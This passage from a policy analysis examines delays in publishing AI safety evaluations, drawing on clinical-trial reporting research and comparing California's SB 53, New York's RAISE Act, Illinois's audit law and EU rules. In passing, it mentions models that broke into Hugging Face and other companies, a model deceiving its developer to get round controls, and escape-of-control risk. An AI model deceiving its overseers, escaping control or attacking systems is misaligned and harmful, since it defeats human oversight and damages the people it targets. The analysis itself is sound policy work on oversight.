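| Evaluation | One test suite on one version of a model, with the names of the tester and the developer |
| Completion date | The day the tester had a final score, or the earliest and latest possible days |
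| Entry to the list | The date on which the evaluation joined the list, and how |
| Release date | The day customers first got the model, including any preview, or "not released" |
| Publication date | The first day on which anyone could read the result, or the earliest and latest possible days |
| Status on the checking date | Public in full, public with cuts, unpublished, or removed |
| Result | Reassuring or alarming, by a rule fixed in advance |

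The entry field helps avoid bias from truncation. An evaluation that was added to the list because somebody published its result can't be used to estimate how long such results usually take to be published. If an evaluation was added late for another reason, such as a company mentioning it five months after the test, it should count among the unpublished results only from the age of five months. The Kaplan–Meier method can handle such late entries.

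The last field would let a researcher test directly for selective reporting by drawing one curve for reassuring results and another for alarming ones. The logrank test, which Clark and colleagues explain, would then show whether the curves differed by more than chance would produce. For unpublished results, the tester or an auditor would have to fill in this field confidentially.

Researchers should save a dated copy of every page they rely on, including pages where they looked for a result and didn't find one, because developers sometimes revise those pages. Two saved copies can also narrow down a missing publication date. If a score is absent from a copy made on 1 March and present in one made on 15 March, the developer published it between those days. Charniga and colleagues advise building such intervals into the estimate instead of treating one chosen day as exact.

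Everyone should also use the same checking date, set before the study begins. Otherwise researchers will tend to recheck companies in the news and find their late results, while results from less famous companies stay marked as unpublished. Later checks, perhaps every three months, should each cover the whole list. They should continue for at least two years, or longer if results are still appearing.

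Finally, the researcher should repeat the calculation under different assumptions:

- Move every uncertain completion date to its earliest and then its latest possible day.
- Count results with cuts as published, and then as unpublished.
- Assume that all of the censored results came out the day after the check, and then that none ever will. In the ten-evaluation example, this puts the share public by six months somewhere between 50% and 70%.
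- Calculate the confidence interval by resampling whole system cards instead of single results, so that one long card doesn't count as 40 independent decisions. Gringras and Salahshoor did the equivalent with journals when they estimated their trend.
- Cut the follow-up short, for example at 12 months instead of 24, and see whether the curve levels off at the same height. If it flattens at 50% in the shorter data and 65% in the full data, some of the results that looked permanently secret after a year were only late, and more may still be on their way.

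## Publication over time in clinical trials and social science

Nobody has a full list of completed AI evaluations, but medical researchers have had large lists of clinical trials for about two decades. Social scientists have found a few smaller lists of their own studies. With such a list, a researcher can count the unpublished results and check whether disappointing ones are more likely to go unpublished.

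### How registration creates the list

A clinical trial tests a treatment on human volunteers. Before enrolling anyone, the researchers can file an entry in a public register, listing what they will test, which outcomes they will measure and when they expect to finish. The entry stays there whatever the results. Anyone can later count the finished trials, which gives the denominator for a publication rate, and see how long ago each one finished.

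Registration spread after several scandals over hidden results. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, report that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over its antidepressant paroxetine. The company had suppressed trial results showing that the drug increased suicidal thoughts in children. According to *Results and Outcome Reporting In ClinicalTrials.gov, What Makes it Happen?*, an international committee of medical journal editors has required since 2005 that researchers register a trial before enrolling anyone if they want to publish it in a member journal. Most academics need publications, so this gave them a strong incentive to register.

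A 2007 US law added a deadline for results. The results of certain drug and medical device trials must be posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the largest register, within a year of the "primary completion date", the day of the last participant's final visit for measuring the main outcome. Clear rules on which trials the law covered took effect only in 2017, and the first results under them were due in January 2018.

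### How many trials met the US deadline

DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, checked every trial they could identify as due to report results under the new rules. These were only 4,209 of the 316,342 trials on the register on 16 September 2019.

| Status on 16 September 2019 | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
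| Submitted within one year | 1,722 | 40.9% |
| Submitted late | 964 | 22.9% |
| Not submitted | 1,523 | 36.2% |

They counted results as reported once the sponsor (the organisation responsible for the trial) had submitted them, even if the register's staff were still checking them. The median time from primary completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the deadline. This is a Kaplan–Meier estimate, so it takes account of the trials that hadn't reported. About 41% of trials had reported at one year, and roughly another 9% did so in the next 59 days, so a fair number of sponsors were only slightly late.

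Sponsors, especially companies, reported much faster as the deadline approached. Companies were more likely than universities to report on time, but less likely to report a trial at all once it was overdue. This may be because companies have staff who track deadlines, so a missed deadline is more often deliberate. Trials sponsored by the US government had the worst record, with 31.4% reported on time.

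Experience mattered even more, with the odds of reporting 17 times as high for the sponsors with the most registered trials as for those with the fewest. This suggests that many results are missing because of poor organisation rather than a wish to hide them.

It's harder to say how much the rules improved reporting. DeVito and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which only 13.4% of trials had reported within a year, but that study included trials the law didn't cover. Data from British universities suggest that a register achieves little without a legal duty to report. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that 1,468 trials, about 90% of those due to report, had no results on the American register in October 2020. US law covered only four of the 1,468. But some of the others may have results in journals, and British universities have less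 reason to keep an American register up to date.

### The latest figures and enforcement

Two estimates from 2026 of the share of trials with missing results are well below the 2019 figure of 36.2%. An internal analysis by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, found no results for 29.6% of the trials that the law very probably covers. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities over missing clinical trial results* cites an independent tracker's figure of 21.5%.

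Part of the improvement reflects the longer time trials have had to report. The oldest trials under the new rules had been overdue for about 20 months in September 2019, but for more than eight years by spring 2026. Only a comparison of trials at the same time after their due dates would show whether sponsors have become more punctual.

The two estimates differ partly because outsiders can't see exactly which trials the law covers. The Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *About the FDAAA Compliance Tracker* says that ClinicalTrials.gov has this information but doesn't publish it, so the institute has to infer it from other fields in each entry for its own tracker. The Good Men Project's *In a Long-Awaited Move, FDA Enforces Trial Result Transparency* mentions an analysis with a much higher figure, in which 59% of trials missed the deadline. That figure matches the findings of DeVito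 and colleagues, and it doesn't contradict the lower ones because it includes trials that reported late.

The FDA can fine a sponsor more than $10,000 a day for each overdue trial, but by the summer of 2026 it had never done so. The FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page listed only eight notices, the earliest from April 2021. After campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its preliminary warnings but refused to commit to fines, citing its discretion, according to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*.

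In March 2026 the FDA sent messages to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that seemed to lack results. In October it sent formal notices to two drug companies, Duchesnay and Addex, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data reporting* (Russo, 2026). Duchesnay had already received an FDA letter about a trial of a drug for nausea in pregnant adolescents.

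TranspariMED expects the March messages to bring out hundreds of missing results, and it plans to check. Campaigners' own reminders have had smaller effects. *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) describes how UAEM, a student-founded campaign group, pressed 39 sponsors with poor records. Their compliance rose by an average of 2.17% in about three months. There was no comparison group, so some of that rise might have happened anyway.

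### Disappointing results take longer

Researchers can also use lists of trials to check whether a trial's result affects how long it takes to be published. In 1998, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis published a study of 109 trials, mostly of HIV treatments, that two research groups funded by the US government ran between 1986 and 1996. A trial counted as positive if the new treatment did significantly better than the alternative. The median time from completion to publication was 1.7 years for positive trials and 3.0 years for negative ones.

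Researchers caused more of that gap than journals did. They took a median of 1.0 year to submit a positive trial and 1.6 years to submit a negative one. Journals then took 0.8 years to publish the positive trials and 1.1 years to publish the negative ones.

A 2007 Cochrane review by Sally Hopewell and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. Positive trials tended to appear four to five years after they began or received ethical approval, and negative or inconclusive ones after six to eight. This evidence on timing is consistent but limited. The review found only two suitable studies, covering 196 trials. One was Ioannidis's, and the other used the records of an Australian hospital's ethics committee. In both, only a little over half of the trials had been published in full.

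A difference in speed can distort the evidence even if every result eventually comes out. Suppose 100 positive and 100 negative trials finish on the same day. Their median delays are 1.7 and 3.0 years, as in Ioannidis's study, and the chance of publication stays constant over time (the last column uses unrounded numbers):

| Years since completion | Positive trials published | Negative trials published | Positive share of published trials |
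|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33 | 21 | 62% |
| 3 | 71 | 50 | 59% |
| 10 | 98 | 90 | 52% |

The true share is 50%, so the bias is nearly gone after ten years. Doctors may still be prescribing the same drug and benefit from the correction then. An AI model is often obsolete within a year, so its users would have only the early results shown in the first row.

### Antidepressants

The best-known study of missing results, published in 2008 by former FDA reviewer Erick Turner and his colleagues, used FDA reviews to follow 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. Drug companies must tell the FDA about the trials they plan to use to win approval for a drug, and the agency reviews the data itself.

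| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published, in line with the FDA's view | Published as if positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of 74 (51%) to be positive. Leaving out trials explains only about half of this gap, because the FDA judged 37 of the 51 published trials (73%) to be positive. The rest of the gap comes from 11 trials that were published as positive although the FDA had not judged them so. The drugs also looked about 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

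Those 11 trials were public, so a count of disclosed results would have missed the second half of the problem. The AI equivalent would be a system card that reports a test but presents an alarming score as reassuring.

### Survey experiments

Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits found a similar list in social science, in the records of TESS, a US programme that lets researchers run experiments within large national surveys. The records include every study the programme accepted. All of these studies met a reasonable standard, because researchers compete for places and a professional survey firm does the fieldwork. In 2014, the three published an analysis of 221 of the studies, from 2002 to 2012, after searching for resulting papers and writing to the researchers.

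Around 60% of the studies with strong results had been published, while only about 20% of those that found no effect had appeared in a journal. About 65% of the studies that found no effect had never been written up.

Most of the gap in publication between null and strong results arose before any journal was involved. About 35% of the studies that found no effect were written up and 20% were published. More than half of those written up were therefore published, a rate not much lower than for strong results. Some researchers said they gave up on null results, even ones they found interesting, because they thought nobody would publish them.

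TESS may be a better guide to AI testing than medicine is. Its experiments are quick and fairly inexpensive, and no billion-dollar drug depends on the results. Some results still went unpublished, apparently because researchers thought writing them up would be a waste of time. AI developers probably also have many results that seemed too dull to publish, and a few that they would rather hide.

### What registration did not fix

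Registration seems to have made it harder for trials to report benefits that weren't real. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large, publicly funded American trials on heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 after 2000, when researchers had to declare their main outcome in advance. Ordinary medical care and other things also changed over those years, so registration may not explain all of the fall.

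Many researchers still register late. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* examined 1,091 trials that finished between 2014 and 2017, long after the journal editors' rule, and found that only 64% had been registered in advance. A researcher who registers late may already have seen some of the data. Late entries also make the registry an unreliable denominator for publication rates, because a researcher with a publishable result has more reason to register than one without.

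The share of the California trials counted as reported also depends on which sources are included. Only 46% had results on the register, while 69% had a journal article. Counting every kind of publication, 58% had reported within two years and 81% within five.

Researchers also switch outcomes, reporting a different measure from the one they registered. If a heart drug fails to reduce deaths, they might report that it reduced hospital visits and leave out the deaths. A team led by Ben Goldacre checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and published the results in 2019. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones, and each added about five new outcomes without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about 58 of the trials, and the journals published only 23 of the letters. A register makes it possible to detect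 switching, but someone still has to compare the entry with the paper.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The biggest difference between clinical trials and AI testing is speed. A researcher who registers a trial before enrolling anyone can't know the result, which will take years to produce. An AI developer can run a test in an afternoon, look at the score, and register the test the next morning as if it were still planned.

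Suppose a developer runs 20 tests on a new model before registering any, and 15 go well. It registers only those 15, runs them again and publishes the results. The register would show a disclosure rate of 100%, even though the developer had published results for only 15 of the 20 tests it ran.

A trial also has a defined end, whereas AI developers rerun tests throughout training, and each rerun could reset the date from which time to publication is counted. Anthropic's review of its cyber evaluations covered 141,006 test runs, and a separate public entry for each would be useless.

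A one-year deadline would also be far too long. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026, and its card for GPT-6.2 is dated 17 November, 257 days later. Under the American rule for trials, the results of GPT-5.4's last tests before release would not be due until early 2027.

Changing the plan midway is less suspicious in AI testing than in clinical trials, where a researcher who changes the main outcome after seeing the data is probably making the drug look better than it is. If an AI model fails because of a badly written prompt, the tester should fix the prompt, because otherwise the test will underestimate what the model can do. A register that discouraged such changes would make the tests less accurate.

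It's also unclear which AI safety results would be slow to appear. In medicine, a positive result usually pleases the sponsor, the researchers and the journals. A high score on a cyber test may help a developer sell a model to security firms but also suggest that the model is dangerous. Academics can write a paper about breaking a model's safeguards but may have nothing to publish if they fail. Academics may publish too many alarming results and developers too few, so Ioannidis's figures aren't a reliable guide to AI safety testing.

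Some AI results are hazardous to publish in full, which is rarely true of trial results, but medicine still has a useful precedent for temporary secrecy. The sponsor of an unapproved product can get a certificate to delay reporting trial results for up to two more years. DeVito and colleagues excluded 666 trials with certificates, about 14% of those past their first year. The register shows which trials have a certificate, so readers can distinguish permitted delays from violations.

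AI has an advantage over clinical trials because a few dozen developers and evaluators probably do most of the important safety testing, while thousands of organisations run trials, many of them rarely. The largest AI developers and evaluators already have staff who write system cards. If experience matters as much in AI as it did for trial sponsors, these developers and evaluators should find a register fairly easy to manage.

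### What a register of planned evaluations would need

Preregistration could still work for AI, but the developer would have to register much earlier. The safest time is before training begins, when there is no model to try the tests on. The developer would list the test suites it intended to run and commit to running them on the final version. It could add tests later, as long as it disclosed whether anyone had already tried each one on that model.

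Each entry would cover one test suite on one version of the model, and give the number of runs, the attempts allowed per task and the score that would count as alarming. For example, a developer might promise to run a cyber suite five times, allow ten attempts at each task and report the average. The evaluation would be complete when the fifth run finished. A later rerun could have its own entry, but it would not change the first entry's completion date.

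If the tester changed a prompt or fixed a bug, it would state in a dated note whether it had already seen a score, and it would also report the result from before the change. If somebody checked, readers could then tell whether the tester had improved the test or switched the outcome.

Developers won't want to announce secret models years in advance. The register could hold a model under a code name and reveal the entry on release, or after a fixed period if the developer cancels the model. Without the fixed period, GPT-6.1 Astra's tests would have stayed hidden. Even a hazardous test could have a visible entry giving its general subject and date, and an outside reviewer could decide how long the details stay private.

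The register should also show publicly whether the deadline applies to each entry. ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't, so the FDA and an independent tracker have different estimates of the share of results that are missing, one a fifth and the other nearly a third.

It would be harder to replace the journals' role in requiring registration, because an AI developer can publish on its own website, where no editor can insist that it register first. For tests by outsiders, though, the developer has much the same role as TESS, because an evaluator can't test an unreleased model until the developer gives it access. If developers and evaluators each filed an entry when access began, every outside test would have two records, and a missing one would be easy to spot. In-house tests have no second party, so an auditor would still have to check their entries.

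## Laws and promises that set a time for publication

The American rule for clinical trials sets a deadline of one year after the trial ends. California's AI law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish a summary of their main safety tests by the day they release a model. New York and Illinois have copied most of its wording. A developer covered by these laws can keep a result private for as long as it holds the model back, and never has to publish it if the model is never released.

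### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and Digital Policy Alert lists it as in force since 1 January 2026. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish a short report by the time they release a model, with details such as its languages and intended uses. Only "large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must publish anything about safety tests. They must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved, and can do so in a system card.

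SB 53's computing threshold is high enough that the law would not have applied to DeepSeek's R1, whose safety results took 240 days to appear. DeepSeek has said that R1's base model had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. A common rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold.

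"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as a risk that the model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaping control. Tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks fall within this definition, but most tests of bias, privacy and health advice don't.

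SB 53 sets no minimum level of detail for the summary. A developer could probably comply by writing that it had tested a model for biological risk and found it below the danger threshold. That statement would give only a conclusion, like OpenAI's statement about GPT-6.1 Astra, and wouldn't count as a disclosed result, so the disclosure rate could stay at zero even if every developer obeyed the law.

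### How the rules compare

The European column combines the EU AI Act with its code of practice for general-purpose models. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report safety tests | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same thresholds as California | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
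| What the public gets | Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments and results | Same | Same, in machine-readable form; also a yearly audit report from 2028 | Summary of the safety report, where needed to assess or reduce the risks |
| By when | Release | Release | Release; audit report within 30 days of receipt | No fixed date |
| What only an authority gets | Summaries on internal use, normally every three months | Same | Same | Full safety report, by release |
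| Deadline for reporting serious incidents to the authority | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Permitted cuts to public documents | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, anything another law protects | Same | Same | Commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
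| In force in December 2026 | Yes | No; starts 1 January 2027 | No; starts 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 | Yes; duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

The three states have the same rules on redaction. The developer must describe what kind of information it cut and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full version for five years. Readers should therefore usually know that something was cut, which some evaluators' contracts don't guarantee.

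The fines are small, since a million dollars is 0.2% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large and much less for the leading developers. In California and New York, the penalty clauses cover only large developers, so a smaller one that publishes no report breaks the law but faces no fine under those clauses. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties in each of the three states, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

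The incident deadlines would apply to few incidents. Most of the definition requires death, injury or a catastrophe on the scale described above. The rest covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The models that broke into Hugging Face and other companies in 2026 were attacking computer systems, so whether those incidents counted probably depends on whether the models also deceived their developers.

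### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows California's law almost word for word on publishing test results. However, California lets a large developer choose its own "reasonable" schedule for reporting on internal use, while New York has to agree to the schedule. New York also creates an office in its Department of Financial Services that can consider further publication requirements, so the state could ask for more detail without passing another law.

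Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits. Neither of the other two states does, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A large developer must hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment can't depend on the findings.

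The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the duties in that part of the law, including the duty to report at release, and can read the unredacted versions of what the developer published. A good auditor could therefore notice if a reassuring summary rests on alarming results. But the auditor doesn't have to repeat any tests, and the developer can ban note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises.

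The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The audit clause sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a slow audit could delay publication by months without anyone missing the 30-day limit.

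Illinois's clause on release reports has no start date of its own, so it presumably applies when the law takes effect in January 2027. But those reports must summarise assessments made under a safety framework that Illinois doesn't require until 2028. This gap should matter little in practice, because California already requires large developers to have such a framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that developers must keep the audit report for the life of the model plus five years. The information on penalties comes from a brief by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments.

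### California's two audit laws

In September 2026, California enacted two more laws, which CIO Dive describes as a framework for independent evaluation and audits. Neither law requires developers to publish test results.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", which assess the risks of AI systems. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application rules and criteria. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers need not hire such an organisation. Designated organisations will report every year to the agency and the legislature on their methods, funding and governance, but not on the models they have assessed. They can redact these reports on the same grounds that SB 53 gives developers.

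The law gives developers one reason to volunteer for an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider the fact that the system had an audit meeting the state's standards, though this doesn't settle the case. State Senator Jerry McNerney's office calls SB 813 a "first-in-the-nation framework" in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. That description is fair for the designation scheme, but Illinois had made audits compulsory two months earlier.

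AB 1405 requires the same agency to set up a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), a registered auditor must give its report to the company it has audited. The digest mentions no duty to publish that report. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its place on the registry. As of December 2026, both laws have been enacted, but their main deadlines are one and two years away.

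### The European Union

The EU AI Act gives regulators more safety information than it gives the public. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act also requires providers to publish a summary of their training data, but not of their safety results.

The code of practice, published in July 2025, adds most of the detail. By the time they put a model on the market, signatories send the AI Office a safety report that describes the evaluations and explains why they consider the remaining risks acceptable. They have to update the report if they have reason to think this justification no longer holds, and otherwise at least every six months for their most capable models. These updates make the code stricter than SB 53 about tests after release. But the public gets only a summary, and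 only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, which leaves a lot to the company's judgement.

### Proposals in Congress

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal proposal, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), in July 2026. It would require large developers to undergo independent audits and provide transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte's office said in a statement that coverage would depend on how much a company invests in AI research and development. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September.

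The bill would also let the government restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty for breaking these emergency rules would be $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), far more than any state can fine a company for a missing report.

The bill's effect on state law may matter more for publication than its penalties. It would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on developers over catastrophic risk from frontier AI, so states might have trouble adding stricter deadlines later. An earlier draft from the same two sponsors, the Great American AI Act, contained a three-year limit on state rules, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. At the start of August, a selective tracker of AI bills by the law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted federal law, the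 TAKE IT DOWN Act, which concerns intimate images shared without consent.

### Voluntary promises

| Promise | Who made it | What they would publish | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies at first | Reports on significant new models, including safety evaluations | No deadline |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Sixteen companies at first | A safety framework, and information on how they were carrying it out | Framework by the February 2025 summit in France; no date for test results |
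| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 version | OpenAI | Scope of testing, capability results and reasons for deployment | With major deployments |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, February 2026 version | Anthropic | Risk reports, with some redactions | Every three to six months |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Six companies | Unclear | Unclear |

All of these promises let companies withhold some information. The 2023 commitments covered dangerous-capability results only as far as companies could disclose them responsibly. The Seoul commitments let companies withhold information if releasing it would increase risk, or if its commercial sensitivity outweighed the benefit to society. OpenAI's framework allows it to redact or summarise results to protect safety or intellectual property.

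Anthropic's schedule is unusual because it follows the calendar. If results arrive evenly through the year and every one goes into the next report, the average wait is half the interval between reports, or six weeks for a three-month schedule and three months for a six-month one. A calendar schedule can also cover models that are never released, and Anthropic's August 2026 report included a score for an internal model. But Anthropic promises to publish reports, not every result, so some results may never appear in one.

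The Accord provides for internal controls and an outside auditor at the companies that signed it, but does not specify how auditors should carry out their reviews. An auditor could read every test result or only interview a few managers. Because the Accord leaves this open and the government's testing framework is confidential, outsiders have little idea what federal oversight involves.

A company that breaks a voluntary promise normally damages only its reputation. But a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, so any date the framework sets for publishing results becomes enforceable. A company can avoid this by putting its more ambitious promises in a separate document.

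### One model under the rules

Suppose a large American developer covered by the laws of all three states finishes testing a model on 15 January 2027. Its staff start using the model in February. The model goes on sale on 15 May, and the developer tests it again in July.

| Result | Duty under the state laws |
|---|---|
| January tests of catastrophic risk, done under the company's framework | Summary public by 15 May |
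| January tests of bias or privacy | None |
| Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, from February | Summary to state authorities, normally every three months; not public |
| July retest of the unchanged model | None |
| July retest for a substantially modified version | Summary public by the release of that version |

The company can keep the January results private for 120 days without breaking any rule. If it postponed the launch until 15 November, it could keep them private for 304 days. If it cancelled the model in April, it would never have to publish them, although state officials might learn something from the reports on internal use, which are exempt from public records requests.

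The biggest gap is that no state sets a date for the company to publish the July retest. Customers are using the model by then, so a bad result matters more to them than it did in January. The company's own framework defines when a model has changed enough to need a new report. If the retest showed that the model was far more dangerous than the company claimed in its May report, repeating the old claim might break the ban on materially misleading statements, but the company could avoid that by saying nothing. In Europe, the code would require the company to update its report to the AI Office if the result undermined the case for the model's safety.

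Publication of an outside evaluator's retest would depend on the evaluator's contract. The state laws require the developer to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it could do so without publishing their findings separately.

### Evidence of compliance so far

Since SB 53 took effect, several large developers have published safety results by release day, as the law requires. They did so in the cards for Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-6 Astra. It is unclear whether the law caused this, because OpenAI had already published its card for o3 and o4-mini on release day in April 2025, more than five months before California enacted SB 53.

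Google's record is slightly better evidence of a change. In 2025, Google took 22 days to publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro and defended the delay by treating the launch as a preview. That defence would probably fail today, because under SB 53, giving outsiders a model to use counts as a release unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google may have changed its practice by the time of Gemini 3.1 Pro because of the law, the public criticism, or both.

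GPT-5.4 Pro had no card of its own, and whether SB 53 required one is less clear. The law applies to new or substantially modified frontier models, and it defines a model by its training. Pro seems to use the same underlying model as GPT-5.4 Thinking. If so, OpenAI could argue that the card for Thinking was enough, even though Pro could do more for a malicious customer. A law that applied to products instead of models would have required a separate card for Pro.

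Outsiders have almost no way to check compliance with the confidential part of California's law. The state's first annual report, due from 1 January 2027, will give anonymised totals for safety incidents, but the law doesn't require it to state how many developers submitted their summaries on internal use or how late those summaries were. New York will publish a list of large developers that have filed a disclosure statement, but the statement covers ownership and contact details, not tests.

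The published summaries may not be accurate. METR based its criticism of Anthropic's August risk report on a comparison of the public and private versions, which Anthropic voluntarily allowed. The auditors in Illinois could make similar comparisons for every large developer from 2028, if they have the expertise and time.

### Whether deadlines produce more disclosure

A deadline makes it easy to notice when a report is missing, because everyone knows a large developer should have one on release day. It also protects a company that wants to publish but worries that its rivals won't, because the requirement applies to all of them at once.

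Clinical trials suggest that publication deadlines work only partly. Sponsors reported results faster as the American deadline approached, even though the regulator had never fined anyone. But more than a third of the trials due by September 2019 still had no results. Compliance should be better in AI, because the law covers only a handful of large companies and journalists notice every major launch.

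The main objection to SB 53 is that it encourages developers to publish little detail. A developer can face a penalty for a misleading claim or for breaking its own framework, but a vague summary carries little legal risk. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise few tests and describe the results in general terms. Some developers publish far more than the law requires, but if a company with a 200-page report came under pressure to cut costs or hide a bad result, the law would let it remove much of the report.

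The risk that developers will test less seems smaller. They need dangerous-capability tests for their own decisions, and if dropping one from the framework is a material change, they must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. A developer worried about publication would find it easier to run the test outside the framework and keep the result private.

The deadline could also lead developers to postpone slow tests until after launch. Suppose a developer plans ten tests and has finished eight by the release date. It can delay the launch by three weeks to finish the other two, and lose sales, or it can launch on time and finish them afterwards, when no state deadline applies. If it launches on time and publishes only what the law requires, the public will see eight of the ten results.

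The release deadline is worth having on balance, and adding a second deadline would address its weaknesses better than extending the first. A developer could have 60 days to publish any result it obtains after a model goes on sale, with more time if it needs to fix a flaw first. It could also be required to list every test it ran under its framework, with a score for each or a reason for omitting it. New York's new office might be able to require some of this under its existing powers. Its rules could then show whether more detailed duties lead to fuller reports or only to narrower frameworks.
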